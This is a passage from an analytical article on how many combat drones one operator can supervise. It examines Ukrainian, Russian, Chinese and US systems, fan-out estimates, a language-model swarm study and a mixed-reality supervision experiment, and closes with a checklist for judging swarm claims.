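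A successful test with 25 drones is weak evidence that a swarm of 690 would work. Kupriienko defines a swarm as a group in which every member has all the information about every other member. There are 300 pairs among 25 drones and 237,705 among 690. Radio traffic wouldn't grow as fast as the number of pairs, because drones can broadcast one message to the whole group and, according to Kupriienko, a large swarm would consist of smaller groups. But Cherevko reports that the drones at one stage exchanged so much information that they overloaded their own network, and the largest test at that point had only 25 drones.

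Price could also keep the groups small. Andrii Chulyk of Sine Engineering estimated that a drone able to find and destroy a target as part of a swarm would cost $2,000 to $3,000, according to Mukhina. A piloted night-flying FPV drone with target-locking software costs about $700. Chulyk's company, which sells autonomy equipment, argues that one automated drone can replace up to ten simpler ones on hard missions. If it replaced only two, a unit short of money would do better with the cheaper drones, though one short of pilots might still prefer the automated drone.

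The most recent detailed account, *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2026), reported on 1 May 2026 that Kupriienko had repeated the figure of 690. The company had spent the previous six or seven months adapting its software to small drones, starting with groups of ten or more FPVs. Kupriienko also acknowledged that such cooperation between drones was not yet widespread.

Kryzhanivska also relays a much larger figure of more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. The officer's unit had flown a little over 100 in about a year. At that rate, flying 100,000 missions in two years would take roughly 500 units, which is hard to reconcile with a technology that isn't widespread. The company may be counting every flight by any drone that carries its software, including drones flown singly.

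Kupriienko acknowledges that a person can intervene if a single drone goes wrong, but that this becomes impossible with a swarm. *Drone Swarms Go to War* says that the operator can abort a mission. The two statements are compatible if the operator can call off the whole attack but can't correct one drone in the middle of it. Kupriienko's answer is to approve an area in advance and make the person who assigns the task responsible for ensuring that no civilians are there.

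### One pilot and five bombers

Lasar's Group, which works along the whole Ukrainian front, has a simpler way to give one pilot more drones. Its heavy bombers fly more than 25 minutes each way to targets 35 to 60 kilometres away. In an ordinary raid, every bomber has its own pilot, who has little to do for most of the flight. The unit now lets route-planning software fly up to five bombers, and one pilot connects to each for a few minutes to line up its strike. Mukhina is relaying a report by the Ukrainian outlet Oboronka.

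The unit had been preparing for this for years, though perhaps not deliberately. Its deputy commander for drone development, who goes by Yuriy-Phoenix, said in LB.ua's *How UAV pilot training has evolved over four years of war* (2026) that the first of its aircraft took off under remote control in May 2022. The bombers use Starlink and software written by the unit's own programmers, some of which helps pilots drop bombs more accurately. With a satellite link, the pilot doesn't have to be within radio range of the bombers and can switch from one to another.

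The fan-out formula predicts how many bombers such a pilot could handle. Suppose the pilot spends 5 minutes on each strike and the transit takes 50 minutes in total:

fan-out = 50 / 5 + 1 = 11

The transit takes more than 50 minutes, so the minimum under this assumption is 11. The unit stops at five, and neither Mukhina nor Yuriy-Phoenix explains why.

With 11 bombers the pilot would be busy all the time, moving straight from one strike to the next. With five, the pilot is busy for 25 minutes out of every 55, or 45% of the time. The 70% limit that Cummings and Mitchell cite would allow seven bombers, so it accounts for four of the six bombers between 11 and five.

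The bombers may also arrive together. If five reach their targets at the same moment, the last waits 20 minutes for the pilot. If 11 do, the last waits 50 minutes, close to an enemy who is trying to shoot it down. The unit can avoid the wait by launching the bombers 5 minutes apart, but then the eleventh bomb falls 50 minutes after the first, which gives the enemy plenty of time to react. Five strikes take 25 minutes from start to finish, so they can still form a single raid.

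The assumed contact time of 5 minutes could also be too low. If the pilot spends another 6 minutes of each flight on take-off, landing or checking the route, the contact time is 11 minutes out of 55. The fan-out is then 55 / 11 = 5, which is the number the unit uses.

Finally, a pilot needs targets for the bombers. Yuriy-Phoenix says that strike pilots have nowhere to fly unless reconnaissance crews supply targets, and that many units have few such crews. A reconnaissance pilot flies for about three hours, looking for tracks and hidden vehicles. If reconnaissance crews find five good targets in an evening, a strike pilot with 11 bombers would have six too many. The pilot could also have more bombers than he can use if the ground crew can't reload them fast enough, as described earlier.

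The most likely causes seem to be the crowding of strikes into one raid and a shortage of targets, because both would limit even a very capable pilot. This would be easy to test by having the unit fly supply drops to scattered positions all night. With no need for surprise and no shortage of destinations, the same pilot should be able to handle seven or eight aircraft.

### How far group control has spread

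*Drone Swarms Go to War* calls swarms a "battlefield staple" in Ukraine. But in July 2026, Robert Tollast, a land warfare researcher, wrote that swarms had appeared to some extent in live-fire trials but that nobody had used them on a meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. He was giving his own view in RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, not the institute's official position. In August, Artem Veselov likewise wrote in Militarnyi that neither side had true swarms at scale and that groups of three, eight or even 25 drones remain tactical.

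Tollast's judgment is the better description. One unit made a hundred-odd attacks in a year, about two a week, in a war where both sides launch thousands of drones. But the two accounts partly describe different things, because Tollast uses "swarm" only for groups that react collectively to new situations. He prefers the term "single operator, multi-platform" for current technology, which fits Lasar's Group and the Ukrainian cargo drones.

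Tollast does not think that the absence of swarms in Ukraine shows they are useless. He argues that armies would miss gains available now if they waited for full autonomy. For example, one team or even one operator with a planning app can direct tens of larger fixed-wing drones on a long-range strike, and simple software can make each drone turn back or change its route when it meets jamming. This argument is persuasive for strikes on fixed targets, but it applies less to drones that have to find a target first, because finding the target is what takes up an operator's attention.

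Richard Drake made the fuller case for having one operator control many drones in a March 2026 commentary for RUSI, which describes him only as a guest contributor. He appears to be the Richard Drake who has led Anduril UK, the British arm of an American company that sells drones and software to control them in groups, so he probably has a commercial interest in the argument.

Drake's case rests partly on training, which takes three to four weeks per operator, and NATO armies would need thousands of operators. Training enough operators for 1,000 drones would take a total of 3,000 to 4,000 weeks if each operator flew one drone, but 600 to 800 weeks if each controlled five. Makers also have to update drones every six to 12 weeks to keep up with enemy countermeasures, and each update can mean more training. The saving would shrink if supervising a group took longer to learn than flying one drone,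 but a supervisor's course would have to be five times as long to eliminate the saving.

Drake also argues that having fewer operators near the front gives the enemy fewer people and radio signals to find. Group control lets a single operator send one drone to find a target, another to confirm it and a third to strike. These are good reasons to want it, even though most of the support staff would have to stay.

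Forecasts far exceed what combat units do. In December 2025 Roman Kostenko, the secretary of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee, said that one operator might control a swarm of hundreds of patrol drones as early as 2026, according to dev.ua's *Swarms of hundreds of drones, controlled by a single operator*. The drones would watch the ground between the two armies, fly back to charging stations and take off again.

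No such swarm seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and the largest publicly reported span in Ukrainian combat is still eight. In November, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence was still working to scale up group control for cargo flights, and it described a single battalion as among the first to use it systematically. Some secret unit may be further along, a few weeks of 2026 remain, and Kostenko said only that such swarms were possible.

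Even if Kostenko's system existed, it might have fewer drones in the air than the forecast suggests. If each drone flies for 30 minutes and charges for an hour, only 100 out of 300 are flying at any time. The operator's workload would depend on how often those drones send alerts. If each of the 100 sends one alert an hour and the operator needs 30 seconds to check it, the checks take 50 minutes of every hour. At two alerts an hour from each drone, one person couldn't keep up.

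### Demonstrations in China and the United States

The largest recent demonstration was Chinese. On 20 January 2026, state television showed a test by the National University of Defense Technology in which one soldier could control more than 200 drones, according to the Asia Society (2026). DroneXL (2026) describes the drones as fixed-wing aircraft that took off from several vehicles at the same time.

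More is known about Atlas, a system built by the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation. In a complete attack at a test range on 25 March 2026, it examined several similar-looking targets, identified one as the command vehicle, launched drones and hit it, according to Army Recognition. This test is more informative than a mass launch because the software had to choose a target. But the testers chose the targets and their surroundings, so the test didn't measure how often the software would mistake a lorry for a command vehicle on a real road.

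The claim that one person can control 96 Atlas drones comes from the manufacturer, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China’s Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026). Report's *China unveils 96-unit Atlas drone swarm system* (2026) says each launch vehicle carries 48 drones and the system also includes a command vehicle and a support vehicle. Launching 96 drones without reloading therefore takes at least four vehicles. If each had a crew of two, the ratio would be 12 drones per person, an eighth of the advertised figure.

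The engineers also say the drones can complete a mission with no signal and "operate entirely on their own without human controls". If so, the operator's span of control is zero while the signal is out, as it was when the link failed in DARPA's CODE flights.

No US demonstration from 2025 or 2026 appears to be as well documented as the 2021 OFFSET trial. Tollast mentions one in which a ground robot launched 20 drones as part of a project on remote demining. StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2026) describes a container from the American company DZYNE whose ten-foot version holds 16 drones. Both figures are the number of drones a machine can launch, not the number a person can supervise.

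Large demonstrations also predate the recent publicity. According to Tollast, researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School controlled 50 drones from one ground station in 2015, and an F-18 fighter released 100 small Perdix drones in late 2016. Ten years later, the usual Swarmer attack uses three drones, so the size of a demonstration has been a poor guide to what combat units would do next.

### What AI takes over and what it leaves

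"AI-enabled" can refer to any of several jobs, and each system automates a different selection of them:

| System | Flying and navigation | Dividing up tasks | Finding targets | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian cargo drones | Software, until the last minutes | Software plans the routes | None needed | Choose the destination and fly the final approach |
| Lasar's Group bombers | Software in transit | Planned in advance | Separate reconnaissance crews | Line up each strike |
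| Swarmer | Software | Software | Software marks possible targets | Choose the area and order the strike |
| Russian V2U | Software | The drones coordinate with each other | Software | Prepare and launch the drones |

Automatic flight and navigation have done the most to raise the number of drones per operator. They are enough for Lasar's Group to give one pilot five aircraft, without target-recognition software. Dividing tasks among drones starts to matter when the drones depend on each other, as when Swarmer's reconnaissance drone plans a route for the bombers.

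The Russian V2U goes furthest towards autonomy. Ukrainian engineers who examined intercepted V2Us found a computer powerful enough to run recognition software but none of the parts an operator would need to control the drones, according to Bondar (2026) in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. The drones appear to choose their own targets and to stay together by looking for markings on each other. Russia has thus removed the operator instead of giving each operator more drones, so nobody can call off an attack after take-off.

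Software that guides a drone only in its last moments makes strikes more effective and the loss of a drone less likely, but doesn't make the pilot's work easier, according to Yuriy-Phoenix. Major Maksym Gromov's unit launched 608 drones with such guidance in five months and reported 436 hits, or 72%, according to Smith (2026), in *Ukraine’s autonomous weapons makers push for industrial scale*. Gromov gave the figures at an event that the manufacturer helped organise, so other units may do worse.

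Maksym Savanevskyi, whose company The Fourth Law sells target-locking equipment, told Mukhina's source that the equipment makes a radio-controlled drone two to four times more effective. If this is roughly right, a pilot who uses it and flies one drone at a time can destroy as many targets as a pilot with two to four ordinary drones. Armies may therefore have less reason to solve the harder problem of controlling several FPVs at once.

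In most of these systems, a person still decides whether to attack. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* finds significant progress in partial autonomy but says that human oversight remains critical in decisions to engage. AI also doesn't load bombs or change batteries, and it can help with jamming only if the drone doesn't need the signal the enemy is blocking.

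### Commanding drones with a sentence

Language models could also turn a goal into orders for each drone. In the system that Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues (2026) built in *UAV-SwarmAgent*, the operator types one sentence, such as a request to check some houses because one might be on fire. A language model picks out the places on a map to inspect, and ordinary software divides them among up to five drones. A small model on each drone then examines the camera pictures and reports anything suspicious.

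The system found the fire, crash or oil spill in 244 of 255 simulated missions. It did so with three different language models, and the operator's typing didn't increase with the number of drones.

No human operators took part, however, so the study can't show whether people would notice the system's mistakes. Some would be easy to miss. In an early version, one language model rescaled the map coordinates without flagging the change, which shifted every route. Sautenkov and colleagues then took the route calculations away from the model. In five of the 11 failed missions, the model placed no waypoints near the incident, and an operator who trusted the search would have concluded that nothing was wrong.

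With this system, the operator no longer plots routes but still has many pictures to check. A typical mission produced 37 for the operator, and when the drones were looking for a burning house, about a third showed no fire. At 10 seconds each, checking 37 pictures would take just over 6 minutes, about as long as the flight with five drones.

Adding drones helped surprisingly little. One drone needed 505 seconds of flight and five needed 363, only 28% less. Every drone has to fly from the base to the search area and back, however many others there are. Sautenkov and colleagues fitted the formula

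flight time = 332 + 174 / N seconds

where N is the number of drones. Even a hundred drones would need more than 332 seconds. For a small area far from the base, two or three drones may be all that one person has a use for.

*FleetScape* involved people but no language model. Six experienced pilots each wore a mixed-reality headset and supervised simulated drones inspecting five buildings. The drones flew themselves, but sometimes one lost its GPS position and needed help. The researchers paused each seven-minute session three times, hid the display and asked the pilots what the drones were doing.

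| Drones | Score for knowing the drones' status (0 to 1) | Points inspected per drone | Points inspected in total | Workload (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 39.6 | 198 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 38.2 | 382 | 5.8 |
| 15 | 0.61 | 32.1 | 482 | 6.3 |

The pilots inspected more when they had more drones, but they knew less about them. With 10 drones they inspected almost twice as much as with five, while their score for knowing the drones' status fell by about a quarter. Output per drone was lower with 15, partly because there were only 532 points to inspect and the drones had covered about 90% of them.

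Most of the professionals considered five drones realistic for actual flights. One called ten "pushing it" and said of 15, "I only do in a simulator". Six people are too few to establish a limit, and they differed widely. But the experiment suggests why one person might reasonably supervise 15 drones photographing walls and far fewer carrying bombs. An operator who misses a drone's problem for a minute during an inspection does little harm, and the researchers could still count the inspection as a success.

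### What a claim should report

To compare a new claim with combat practice, a reader needs to know:

- **Physical drones active at once.** Drones on the ground, in the launcher or in a simulator don't count, and the usual number matters more than the record.
- **Everyone on site.** This includes planners, launch crews and safety staff as well as the person at the controls.
- **Jamming.** The claim should say which signals the enemy or a test team blocked, and for how long.
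- **Strikes approved per operator.** An hourly number shows how much time the operator had for each decision.
- **Duration.** Someone may manage for 20 minutes what nobody could manage for a whole shift.
- **Losses.** A large group is less impressive if half of it crashes because the operator is busy elsewhere.

The table applies this list to Swarmer's usual attack and to the Lasar's Group raid, with one point for a clear answer and half a point for a partial one.

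| Fact | Swarmer's usual attack | Lasar's Group raid |
|---|---|---|
| Physical drones active at once | Three (1) | "Up to five", with no usual number (½) |
| Everyone on site | Operator, planner and navigator, but no launch crew (½) | Only the pilot (0) |
| Jamming | Works with rare contact, but no account of jamming in an attack (½) | Not reported (0) |
| Strikes approved per operator | The operator orders each attack, but no rate (½) | A few minutes per strike, but no total (½) |
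| Duration | Not reported (0) | Transit time, but not how long a pilot keeps this up (½) |
| Losses | Not reported (0) | Not reported (0) |
| Total | 2½ out of 6 | 1½ out of 6 |

Both claims are still more useful than the figure of 690, which scores zero because it describes software and nobody has reported a flight. A low score doesn't mean that a claim is false. Units at war have good reasons to hide their losses and the size of their crews, and the officer who spoke to The Wall Street Journal disclosed more than most.

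The missing loss figures matter most for judging whether the pilot with five bombers does as well as five separate pilots. Suppose five pilots lose one bomber in 50 flights and a single pilot loses three. The unit then loses two extra bombers per 50 flights but frees four pilots, which is probably worthwhile. If the single pilot loses 15, it probably isn't. A manufacturer that runs its own tests has less reason for secrecy, because it could publish this comparison without revealing anything about a unit at the front.
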